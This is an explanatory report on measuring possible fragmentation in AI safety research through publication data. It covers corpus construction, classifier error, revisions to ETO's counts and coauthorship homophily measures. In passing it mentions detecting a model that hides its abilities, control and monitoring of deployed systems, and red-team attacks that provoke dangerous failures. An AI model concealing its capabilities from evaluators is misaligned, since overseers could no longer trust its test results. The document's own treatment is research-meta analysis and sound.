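# Can publication data warn of fragmentation in AI safety research?

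## What a split in AI safety research would be, and what papers can show of it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through behaviour their makers did not intend or through misuse. Researchers test what a model can do before a company releases it, look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour, and build tools to monitor and stop it once people are using it. The field has no clear boundary. In a 2022 brief, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, described AI safety as mainly technical work on unintended behaviour, but conceded that the term is "a fuzzy catch-all" for a range of problems.

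*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer outline. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that meet their specifications, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for the failures and misuse that still happen.

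AI safety researchers work at universities, AI companies, government institutes and non-profits in many countries. A split would mean that some of these groups stopped working together, stopped reading one another's work, or began testing AI systems in ways that nobody could compare.

A split in AI safety research matters to people outside the field because harm from AI crosses borders more easily than the research does. Bengio and colleagues point out that misuse or malfunction that starts in one place can hurt people anywhere. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. If a laboratory in Shanghai found a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities, and nobody in San Francisco heard of it, users of American models would go without the protection it could offer.

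Governments also rely on this research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) aims to give policymakers a common body of evidence on AI risks, which is hard to do if the researchers who supply the evidence no longer check each other's results. Diplomats also get further in talks on AI safety if both delegations mean the same thing by "loss of control" or a failed safety test. In mid-November 2026, MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected American and Chinese officials to hold such talks shortly before their presidents met in Shenzhen.

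### Three places where the field might divide

**The United States and China.** The two governments treat AI as a field of competition, and their safety institutions have partly divided accordingly. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members of an international network of government bodies that test AI models, including the United States but not China. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report.

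That evidence is about governments, and researchers may behave differently. The same report's writing group includes people from Stanford and from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. But the New York University computer scientist Ren Mengye describes colleagues who wonder whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. This account appears in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), published a few weeks after the NeurIPS machine learning conference briefly barred institutions under US sanctions.

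**Safety and ethics.** *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) defines AI ethics research as work on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. It defines AI safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how often the two communities write papers together, and traces part of the difference between them to how each explains failure. Safety researchers tend to suspect that the developers gave the system the wrong objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to look at the institutions around the system and the old inequalities in its data.

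Each side also has a recurring complaint about the other. Critics of AI safety argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics argue that a demand for "justice" gives engineers little guidance on what to change in a model.

The changing scope of the International AI Safety Report is a concrete sign of this division. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts along with the dangers of advanced systems. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say they did so because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, assess the broader concerns. The change may well be a division of labour, but it also leaves readers of the newer edition with less about what ethics researchers study.

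**Companies and universities.** A few companies build the most capable models and decide who may examine them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI systems internally to oversee other AI systems, including for safety evaluations, and they ask for secure access so that independent outsiders can check. According to CADE's summary of the International report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep proprietary control over key information. Company and university researchers do know one another, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the Singapore Consensus alongside university professors. But university researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment that a company ran on its own unreleased model.

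Researchers on the same side of one of these divisions may be on opposite sides of another. A fairness researcher at an American company, for example, may share only two of the three positions with a colleague there. An analyst therefore has to measure each division separately and can infer little about one from a result about another.

### Separation, fragmentation and specialisation

*Separation* is how far exchange between two research communities at a given time falls below the level expected from their sizes. If 1,000 researchers in two equal groups picked partners at random, about half of all partnerships would cross between the groups. If the groups had 900 and 100 members, only about 18% would (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An observed share of 18% would therefore indicate strong separation between the equal groups but none between the unequal ones.

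Dividing the observed share by the expected share gives a simple measure of this. A result of 1 means the groups mix as much as expected from their sizes. In the example, the result for the equal groups is 0.36.

*Fragmentation* is separation that grows over time, so detecting it takes more than one measurement. If two communities score 0.4 in 2020, 2023 and 2026, they are far apart but not fragmenting. If another pair's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.6 over the same years, that pair is fragmenting, even though its members still exchange more than those of the first pair. *Decoupling* is fragmentation between researchers based in the United States and researchers based in China. The definition goes by where people work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as US-based.

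Neither separation nor fragmentation is bad in itself. Fields specialise as they grow. Someone who studies how chatbots affect vulnerable users has little need to write papers with someone who proves theorems about reward functions. Two groups that work apart are also less likely to overlook the same things. Specialisation becomes worrying when groups work on the same problem but do not exchange results.

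Ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers study "interpretability", but as Roytburg and Miller observe, both deal with the fact that nobody can easily see why a model produced a given answer. If the two groups ignored each other's work on this shared problem, division of labour would be a poor explanation, though it would explain a lack of exchange on subjects that only one group studies. A careful analyst would therefore measure exchange within shared topics as well as across the whole field.

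### Three kinds of link

Published papers record several sorts of contact between researchers, and the sorts can come apart.

*Coauthorship*, in which two people put their names to the same paper, is the best public evidence that they worked together. Roytburg and Miller use it as a stand-in for active collaboration and acknowledge that it leaves out other forms of intellectual exchange. If two communities have no joint papers, they seldom complete published projects together, but they may still talk, and their meetings may never lead to a paper. For example, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff.

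The same is true of much US–China contact. China Focus' prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. The essay argues that research cooperation grew while cooperation between the governments broke down. A count of joint papers could miss most of the activity that argument is based on.

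Coauthorship can also overstate collaboration. If a database treated 100 contributors to a consensus document as coauthors, that one document would create 4,950 pairs of "collaborators", many of whom may have exchanged only a few comments.

A *citation* is a reference from one paper to another, and it roughly shows how ideas travel. Citations can go in only one direction, with one community reading and citing another that never cites it back. They can also continue despite some pressures that end coauthorship. A university lawyer can talk a professor out of a joint project with a Chinese laboratory but can hardly stop the professor from reading that laboratory's papers.

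When two groups don't cite each other, little of one group's work probably enters the other's arguments. But researchers may also have learned of an idea from a talk or a textbook, cited a later paper that repeated it, or been unable to read the language of the original. A citation also doesn't imply agreement. Silva cites several documents from the safety community to dispute their idea of what counts as a catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller chose coauthorship over citations partly because they regard citations as a noisy and imperfect signal of how readers received a work.

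*Shared benchmarks* make results comparable. A benchmark is a standard test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of programming tasks sorted by how long each would take a human professional. When two laboratories run the same benchmark, each can tell whether the other's safety method works better than its own, even if their staff have never met. But differences in the settings under which a model produces its answers, or in the scoring rules, can make two scores on the same test incomparable. In guidance completed in 2026, AISI and its partner institutes ask evaluators to attend to both.

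Two communities that share no benchmarks cannot easily check or build on each other's measurements, but they may still agree about the risks. Perhaps they use different benchmarks because they ask different questions. Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers rely on deliberate attacks to provoke dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit systems for hidden bias. There can also be good reasons to keep test material secret. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about evaluation methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as tests on biological weapons, which could help an attacker or leak into the next model's training data.

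### Where the data come from

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of who writes publications, where they work, what they cite and how these things change. Librarians and research funders have long used it to compare journals and universities. Analysts can use the same records to count links between communities.

OpenAlex is a free index of more than 477 million scholarly works, including journal articles, conference papers, books, theses and datasets. It launched in January 2022 and is run by a non-profit organisation. It links each work to its authors, their institutions and their funders, and anyone may download and reuse the whole dataset. Much of the collection comes from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft discontinued in 2021, and from Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications.

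CSET, which studies emerging technologies and their consequences for security, opened a free public data platform called the *Emerging Technology Observatory* (ETO) in 2022. ETO's Country Activity Tracker follows AI research, patents and investment by country. Its best-known tool for studying research communities is the Map of Science, which sorts the world's literature into nearly 92,000 research clusters, groups of papers linked by citations and similar text. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* reports that the map used to rely on citations alone, and that some of the resulting clusters contained articles on very different themes.

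The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes the Map as a picture of research at a single point in time, which does not show how clusters branched or merged. An analyst can use the Map to look for separation today. To find fragmentation, the analyst has to apply the same measure year by year to dated records of individual papers, such as those in OpenAlex.

### What an early warning has to do

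An early warning is a signal that comes long enough before an event for people to act and is seldom false. Publication data could describe a split in great detail without meeting either condition.

A forecast of fragmentation needs a specific event that anyone can check, which "the field is splitting" does not provide. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes checkable forecasts of research growth. Its Map flags clusters that ETO expects to show "extreme growth", defined as growth of 8% or more a year over the next three years. A forecast of a split could take the same form: "By the end of 2029, joint safety papers between the United States and China will have stayed below half the expected level for two years running." This can be checked even though the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

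A warning also needs *lead time*, the interval between the warning and the event. Two researchers may stop working together in spring and still publish their last joint paper the following year. Databases also take time to update, and ETO advises caution with data from the most recent one to two years. A fall in joint papers may therefore become visible only long after the partnerships have ended, too late to serve as a warning. The lead time needed depends on the remedy. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, workshops and meetings for doctoral students, which organisers would probably need a year or so to set up. Rebuilding trust between universities in rival countries would take longer.

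False alarms are a problem because the *base rate* of splits, meaning how often they happen in comparable cases, may be low. Suppose that 5 of 100 pairs of research communities will split, and that a signal correctly flags 4 of those 5 but wrongly flags one in ten of the other 95. It will raise about 14 alarms, roughly 10 of them false. Whether a funder should act on such a signal depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary workshop would waste a little money, but a mistaken public announcement that American and Chinese safety researchers are decoupling could do real damage, because people who believe that joint work is ending have less reason to start any.

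## Deciding which papers count as AI safety research

Before counting links, an analyst must choose the *safety corpus*, the set of papers that will count as AI safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety* notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories. Two sensible analysts can therefore choose very different sets. If an analyst's set changes between measurements, the result can change too, which may raise a false alarm even if researchers' behavior has stayed the same.

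### Four ways to build a corpus

The simplest method is a keyword search. The analyst lists terms such as "reward learning" and keeps every paper whose title or abstract contains one. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it misses relevant papers that use different terms and includes papers in which a listed term means something else.

Citation clusters, the basis of the original Map of Science, avoid the problem of vocabulary. The analyst keeps the clusters that seem to be about safety. This method also includes any papers on other topics in those clusters and misses safety papers in the clusters left out.

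An analyst can also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to mark new papers as relevant or not. It handles varied wording, but it reproduces the judgement of the people who labelled the examples.

Experts can instead read papers and pick the relevant ones by hand. The resulting list contains few irrelevant papers, but it is small, goes out of date quickly and over-represents work the experts already know.

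*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four automatic methods on an easier task, finding papers about AI in general. The methods were keywords, clusters, a classifier and "fields of study", which scores how closely a paper's text resembles Wikipedia's text on each subject. The study measured *precision*, the share of selected papers that are about AI, and *recall*, the share of all AI papers that the method finds.

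| Method | Precision on labelled preprints | Recall on labelled preprints | Share of top AI conference papers found | Chinese share of papers selected from the full database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 50% | 44% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 44% | 41% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% | 35% |
| Classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% | 38% |

The classifier did best, but its training data included many of the conference papers. The keyword search missed half of those papers despite using 104 English terms that CSET had refined over two years.

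The four methods together selected 5 million papers from a database of 72 million publications, but all four selected only about 595,000 of the same papers. Switching from clusters to keywords would raise China's measured share of AI research by nine percentage points. AI safety has a vaguer boundary than AI, so the sets of papers selected by different methods would probably differ even more.

The meaning of keywords also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer its training, was once a safety topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was standard practice. A search for "human feedback" would now return papers by many engineers who have never worked with the field's earlier researchers. Including those papers would make the corpus look more divided, even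 if the earlier researchers' ties to one another had not weakened.

A badly chosen corpus can also hide a split. If two communities use different words, a keyword list drawn up by one will miss the other's papers. A citation cluster centred on one community will also leave out the other if they seldom cite each other. The remaining papers will look well connected because the method has excluded the other community's work.

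### The 2022 CSET brief

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, combined keywords, clusters and reading by hand. They looked for three topics:

- **Robustness:** keeping AI systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.
- **Interpretability:** understanding how a model works inside.
- **Reward learning:** having a system learn what people want, where the usual approach gives it a fixed objective.

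From three overviews of safety research they drew up 25 search terms. They left out "distributional shift", a standard term in robustness research, because authors use it across much of machine learning. Then they narrowed CSET's Map of Science in three steps:

1. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a search term and at least 50% were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
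2. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those on other subjects, which left 13.
3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, estimated how many papers were relevant, and discarded clusters below 40%. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

The 5% threshold is low because many relevant papers use none of the search terms. It also lets in a lot of unrelated work, so reading by hand was essential. One rejected subject was spelling correction, which probably passed the threshold because its papers use the search term "error correction".

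Toner and Acharya estimate that about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers were relevant, so roughly one in six was not. These estimates are shaky, because for one reward-learning cluster the two report a relevant share of 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix, with a stated margin of 10 points.

The final corpus also leaves out work that many safety researchers would regard as central. One cluster contained "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya described this cluster in an appendix but left it out of the eight clusters they counted, because most of its papers were not technical work on a particular type of safety. One of the eight, on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), supplied 4,406 papers, or 29% of the total.

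The choice of topics also affects comparisons between countries. Toner and Acharya found that Chinese research on robustness was growing rapidly, but that China was far behind the United States in interpretability. If an analyst added more interpretability papers to the corpus, China would appear to contribute less to AI safety research as a whole.

### How new software can split a cluster

The eight clusters no longer existed when the brief came out. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* records that in August 2021 CSET added data to the Map, adopted a more stable clustering method, and gave every cluster a new number. Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the most similar cluster in the new version.

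The clusters changed again in December 2025, when the Emerging Technology Observatory introduced the Map's current mix of citations and text. The Observatory warned users to treat the new clusters as separate entities because they do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

The Emerging Technology Observatory explains that its clustering algorithm involves some randomness, so different runs often put the same paper in different clusters even when the method stays the same. Its staff reduce the problem by setting aside unstable links and papers with few citations, but each full update still recalculates all the clusters from scratch.

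Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 interpretability papers, 600 by American researchers and 400 by Chinese researchers. After an update, the software moves most of the Chinese papers to a separate cluster, perhaps because their abstracts use slightly different vocabulary. An analyst following the original cluster would see the Chinese authors disappear and might report a split, even though every citation between the two groups remained. A cluster that divides between two versions of the Map is therefore evidence of fragmentation only if the links between the papers have also weakened.

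### Three counts of AI safety research

ETO uses a classifier for its own counts of safety papers. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. The definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment with human values and unwanted bias. It excludes arguments about what fairness means and most research on privacy, and usually excludes public policy.

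Only some AI ethics papers would therefore count as AI safety research. For example, a paper on removing racial bias from a hiring model would count, but one on whether fairness requires equal outcomes would not.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) defines the field differently, putting ethics and fairness in a category separate from safety. It used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found 2,328 safety papers, 4.2% of the total. Nobody could use those papers alone to test whether safety and ethics researchers are drifting apart, because most of the ethics papers are missing. The early years also have few safety papers. Only nine date from 2019, so one or two more or fewer joint papers would substantially change any measure for that year.

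To build its classifier, the Emerging Technology Observatory had staff label 2,806 papers by hand. Other researchers relabelled 256 of them and agreed with the original labels 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words or dates, used the rules to label thousands more papers, and trained the classifier on the result. Rules based on publication dates could distort the changes over time that the data is meant to show.

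In ETO's test, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. At those rates, for every 1,000 papers it selects, about 270 are not AI safety research, and it misses about 185 other papers that are.

ETO has published three counts of AI safety papers. The first appeared in *The state of global AI safety research* and the second, a year later, in *Still a drop in the bucket*. The newest is on the *AI safety* page of its Research Almanac, a dashboard of research trends. A paper counts for a country if at least one author works there.

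| Years covered | Safety papers | Share with US authors | Share with Chinese authors | Papers with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 |

*The US paper counts in the first two rows, and the total in the last row, follow from ETO's other figures.*

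On these numbers, the American share of AI safety research has almost halved. Simple arithmetic shows why that reading is unsafe.

The first two counts have five years in common, 2018 to 2022. The second drops 2017 and adds 2023. Suppose that ETO's records for the five shared years had stayed the same:

- ETO reported growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022. If growth was steady, about 2,200 of the first 30,000 papers came from 2017.
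- The year 2023 would then have to supply 45,000 − (30,000 − 2,200) = 17,200 papers.
- If 40% of the 2017 papers had US authors, that is about 900 papers. The year 2023 would have to supply 13,500 − (12,000 − 900) = 2,400 papers with US authors.
- The American share in 2023 would be 2,400 ÷ 17,200, or about 14%.

So the American share would have had to fall from around 40% to 14% in a single year. Even if every paper from 2017 had an American author, the share in 2023 would be only about 22%. The number of American papers would also have fallen by about a third from 2022 to 2023, a year when ETO found an especially large increase in safety research worldwide.

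A revision to the data or a classifier is a much more likely explanation. China's share stayed at 12% and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%, so neither gained what the United States lost. Papers with no known country may account for some of the difference. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts these in the total but doesn't assign them to any country, so a batch of new records with missing affiliations would lower the American share.

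ETO has not named a cause, but one possible cause is an update to the classifier that identifies AI research. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) mention in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that they had updated it. ETO runs its safety classifier only on papers that this classifier has already marked as AI research, so an update changes which papers the safety classifier can select, even if the definition of safety stays the same.

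ETO's newest count has about 1,700 fewer American papers than its previous one. The new count replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the number, since ETO reports that American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO must therefore have removed or reassigned older papers when it revised the data.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO had rebuilt how it matches authors to institutions and countries, and warns that some counts would fall as a result. ETO had also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions, so the new matching of authors to countries probably matters more here. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the newest count uses the revised data.

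Comparisons within one edition are safer, because ETO processed all the years in the same way. In the newest edition, the number of papers with US authors grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the number with Chinese authors grew 365%. This shift towards China is probably real, but it doesn't by itself show fragmentation, because American and Chinese researchers could still be working together as much as the sizes of the two groups would predict.

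### Why OpenAlex has no ready-made safety field

OpenAlex is an attractive source for a safety corpus because it is open, but its subject labels were not designed for building one. OpenAlex's *Topics* describes a hierarchy of 4 domains, 26 fields, 252 subfields and 4,516 topics. OpenAlex built the topics with researchers at Leiden University by grouping papers that often cited one another. A language model then named each group, and OpenAlex fitted the groups into the subject categories of Scopus, a commercial database.

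OpenAlex has no field for AI safety, which cuts across the traditional subjects. It gives each paper up to three topics, but only the primary topic determines the paper's field. This labelling can hide a paper's subject. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, gives the example of an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China that had no label connected with law. Similarly, a search for computer science papers could miss a paper on the safety of a diagnostic model if its primary topic were "Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Education".

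Topic assignments can also change suddenly. In October 2026 OpenAlex replaced the program that assigns them. In OpenAlex's test on randomly chosen works, the new program's primary topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7% of the time, up from 24.8% for the old one. OpenAlex acknowledges that this test favours the new program. On preprints, where authors had chosen a category, the improvement was smaller, from 75% to 83% at the level of fields.

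The topics kept their names and numbers, but the papers listed under a topic in September 2026 may be quite different from those listed under it in November. OpenAlex also left the "last updated" date on its records unchanged. An analyst who downloads only recently updated records would therefore have old topics on some papers and new topics on others, and could mistake the mixture for a change in the field.

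When no label fits a subject, OpenAlex's *Aboutness Overview* suggests searching the text directly, though this makes the results harder to compare with other people's. The nearest thing to a safety field is a free outside add-on from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses its own classifier to mark OpenAlex papers as AI safety or not. The mark is missing for papers without an English title or abstract, and ETO updates the file every month.

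### A procedure for keeping false signals out

An analyst should start by freezing the corpus, which means saving the list of papers, their authors and affiliations, the download date, and the version of every classifier or set of topics used. OpenAlex has made this easier for older studies by publishing all its topic assignments as they stood on 5 October 2026.

The next step is to check a random sample by hand. Two people should label it separately, because ETO's experience suggests that they will disagree on about one paper in four. The sample should include rejected papers as well as selected ones, because recall can't be estimated from selected papers alone. If precision is 73%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 selected papers and about 4 with 400.

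Each community and period needs its own sample, because a classifier might work well on American papers and poorly on Chinese ones, or well on papers from 2020 and poorly on newer ones that use different terms. Such errors can look like a trend or hide a real one. For example, if the corpus contains many ordinary computer vision papers with both American and Chinese authors, those papers could hide a decline in collaboration between American and Chinese safety researchers.

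The analyst should then repeat the analysis on a second corpus. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* advises treating the findings of any single analysis as limited and open to revision. The second corpus must be built with a different method, or it will repeat the same mistakes. ETO's counts and its add-on for OpenAlex depend on the same classifier, so agreement between them would prove little. Agreement between results from ETO's corpus and from the conference papers that a language model sorted in 2026 would be more convincing, provided the analyst allows for their different definitions of AI safety research.

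Finally, the analyst should recompute every past year whenever the data or software changes. Suppose exchange between two communities in 2024 was 0.60 of the expected level in the old data, but revised data give 0.50 for 2024 and 0.49 for 2025. In the revised data, exchange fell by only 0.01. Comparing the old 2024 figure with the new 2025 figure would show a fall of 0.11, of which 0.10 is due to the revision.

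## Measuring separation in coauthorship networks

Once the corpus is chosen, an analyst can link each pair of coauthors and measure how sharply the network divides into groups. Laber and Klein (2026) point out in *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* that any measure of this kind depends on three choices: what counts as an interaction, what makes two people similar, and which null model represents chance. In AI safety research, similarity is the hardest to define because no database records whether someone is a "safety" or an "ethics" researcher.

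### Five measures on a network of eight people

Suppose that four safety researchers (A, B, C and D) and four ethics researchers (E, F, G and H) have ten coauthorship links:

- **Within safety:** A–B, A–D, B–D, C–D
- **Within ethics:** E–F, E–G, E–H, G–H
- **Between the groups:** D–E, D–F

*Homophily* is the share of links that join members of the same group:

homophily = links within groups ÷ all links = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

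*Assortativity* corrects homophily for the level that chance would produce. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

r = (H − C) ÷ (1 − C)

where H is homophily and C is the chance level. To find C, count the ends of the links. Ten links have 20 ends, of which safety researchers hold 10 and ethics researchers 10. If the ends paired up at random, 25% of links would join two safety researchers and 25% would join two ethics researchers. C is therefore 50%, and r = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

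A value of 0 means the groups mix at random, and 1 means they never mix. For scale, Newman calculates 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study. American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own conference, have a value of 0.59.

Newman also shows how to estimate the margin of error in r by removing each link in turn, recalculating r, adding up the squared changes and taking the square root. In the example this gives 0.29, so ten links are far too few to estimate r precisely.

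*Path length* is the number of links on the shortest route between two people. From A to G the route is A–D–E–G, which is three steps. The average is 2.25 steps for the 16 pairs that cross between the groups and 1.33 for pairs within either group:

gap = cross-group average − within-group average = 2.25 − 1.33 = 0.92 steps

*Reachability* is the share of pairs within a given number of steps of each other. Within two steps, it is 62.5% (10 of 16) for cross-group pairs and 100% for pairs in the same group. Unlike average path length, it can include pairs with no route between them.

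*Bridge concentration* is the share of shortest cross-group routes that pass through a chosen few authors, usually those with the most links:

bridge concentration = cross-group routes that include the chosen authors ÷ all cross-group routes

D is on all 16 routes, counting those that start at D, so the result is 100%. If D retired, the two groups would have no connection, and homophily would rise to 100% even though nobody else had changed their behaviour.

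### Two ways to work out what chance would produce

An analyst can test whether the labels matter by *shuffling* them, keeping every link in place and reassigning the four "safety" and four "ethics" labels at random. There are 70 ways to do this in the example.

| Measure | Actual labels | Average with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 80% | 43% |
| Average cross-group path | 2.25 steps | 1.86 steps |
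| Cross-group pairs within two steps | 62.5% | 79% |
| Cross-group routes through D | 100% | 75% |

Only 2 of the 70 arrangements, the original and its mirror image, have homophily of 80% or more, so the probability of getting such a result by chance is 2 ÷ 70, or about 3%. The last row shows that an author can look like a bridge between groups just by having many coauthors. D has so many coauthors that D would be on three-quarters of the routes between two randomly chosen groups.

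The other null model, *rewired links*, keeps everyone's label and number of links but swaps their partners. For example, replacing A–B and G–H with A–G and B–H lowers homophily from 80% to 60%. After many swaps in a large network, homophily settles close to C. Comparisons between countries need more complex null models because countries differ greatly in size and output.

Both methods treat links as separate events, but papers create them in batches. For example, a paper with three safety authors and one ethics author creates three links within the safety group and three between the two groups.

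Laber and Klein therefore review measures that treat each paper as a unit and count how many of its authors belong to each group. These measures can also mislead, because some patterns are mathematically impossible, as Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg (2021) showed in *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily*. On three-author papers, for instance, safety and ethics researchers cannot both exceed the chance level in every kind of paper where they form the majority. An analyst who found this pattern in only one group might blame the other group's attitudes, even though both groups could not have shown it. Mixing can also vary with team size, so two-author and ten-author papers are worth reporting separately.

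### Safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller applied most of these measures to real papers in a study that appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security.

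The dataset began with papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 are "pure safety", the 2,959 that scored 0 are "pure ethics", and the 609 in between are "mixed". Roytburg and Miller scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

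Homophily in this network was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Both null models gave p-values well below 0.01, but Roytburg and Miller do not report the average homophily under those models.

If two groups of 1,233 and 1,003 people had the same number of links per person, the chance level would be 0.551² + 0.449², or about 50%. This estimate leaves out the mixed authors, who make up more than half of the network. If they formed a third group, the chance level would be 38%.

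Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated mixed authors in this calculation, but their percentages are exactly consistent with there being only two groups. In that case, 46.9% of links joined two safety researchers, 36.2% joined two ethics researchers, and 16.9% joined one of each.

The homophily calculation most likely assigned each mixed author to the side they leaned towards. It can't simply have left them out, because homophily among pure authors is 100% by definition. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since that paper would need a score of both 1 and 0.

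On that reading, the chance level is still about 50% and assortativity is about 0.66, slightly above Newman's figure for race among sexual partners. Cross-group links are about 34% as common as expected from each group's number of links. If the labels are accurate, the groups are strongly separated.

In a second network, which linked papers that shared an author, homophily was lower, at 71.2%. The same arithmetic gives an assortativity of about 0.40. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to people who write one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers, connecting two bodies of work whose other authors have never collaborated.

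The evidence on reachability is weaker. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. The December 2025 preprint also gives 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average was one percentage point and not statistically significant.

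The chance level of 21.5% also looks too high. Shuffling labels doesn't change any routes, so the shuffled average should equal the share of all pairs that are within five steps. For groups of 1,233 and 1,003, the three percentages average 18.6%. Roytburg and Miller probably included mixed authors when they shuffled the labels, and these authors are likely to have written more papers and to have more links. Against 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6.

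### How labels from the same papers raise homophily

The main doubt about the 83.1% is that Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to label authors and to link them. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and moves both their scores towards safety.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Its researchers have no preference for either field and choose each paper's topic by coin toss. Each has written three papers and is labeled with the field of the majority. Two coauthors have one of their three papers in common.

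Each coauthor has a 75% chance of being labelled with the joint paper's topic, since only one of their other two papers needs to be on that topic. The two coauthors therefore get the same label 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), although nobody in the model prefers their own group. If they wrote two of their three papers together, their labels match 75% of the time. With five papers each and one in common, they match 57% of the time.

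Neither null model corrects for this. Shuffling the labels disconnects them from the authors' papers, so the average returns to about 50% and the extra 12.5 points look like a real preference. Rewiring has the same flaw because it breaks up the partnerships that produced the labels. A better null model would shuffle the topics among the papers and then relabel every author.

The problem is worst for people with few papers, and Roytburg and Miller required only two. Errors in the labels could have the opposite effect, since random mistakes would blur the two groups and lower homophily. In a test described in the preprint, the keywords had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the scores still depend on the keywords. It isn't clear from the published figures which effect is larger, so 83.1% is best treated as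 a rough estimate.

There are at least three ways to avoid circular labels:

- **Use other papers.** For each pair of coauthors, ignore their joint papers and label them from the rest. In the coin-toss model, this brings homophily back to 50%. It excludes people who have only ever published together.
- **Use earlier papers.** Label authors from their work in 2020–2022 and count links in 2023–2025. This suits forecasting, because the labels exist before the links do. But it leaves out newcomers, who are numerous in a growing field.
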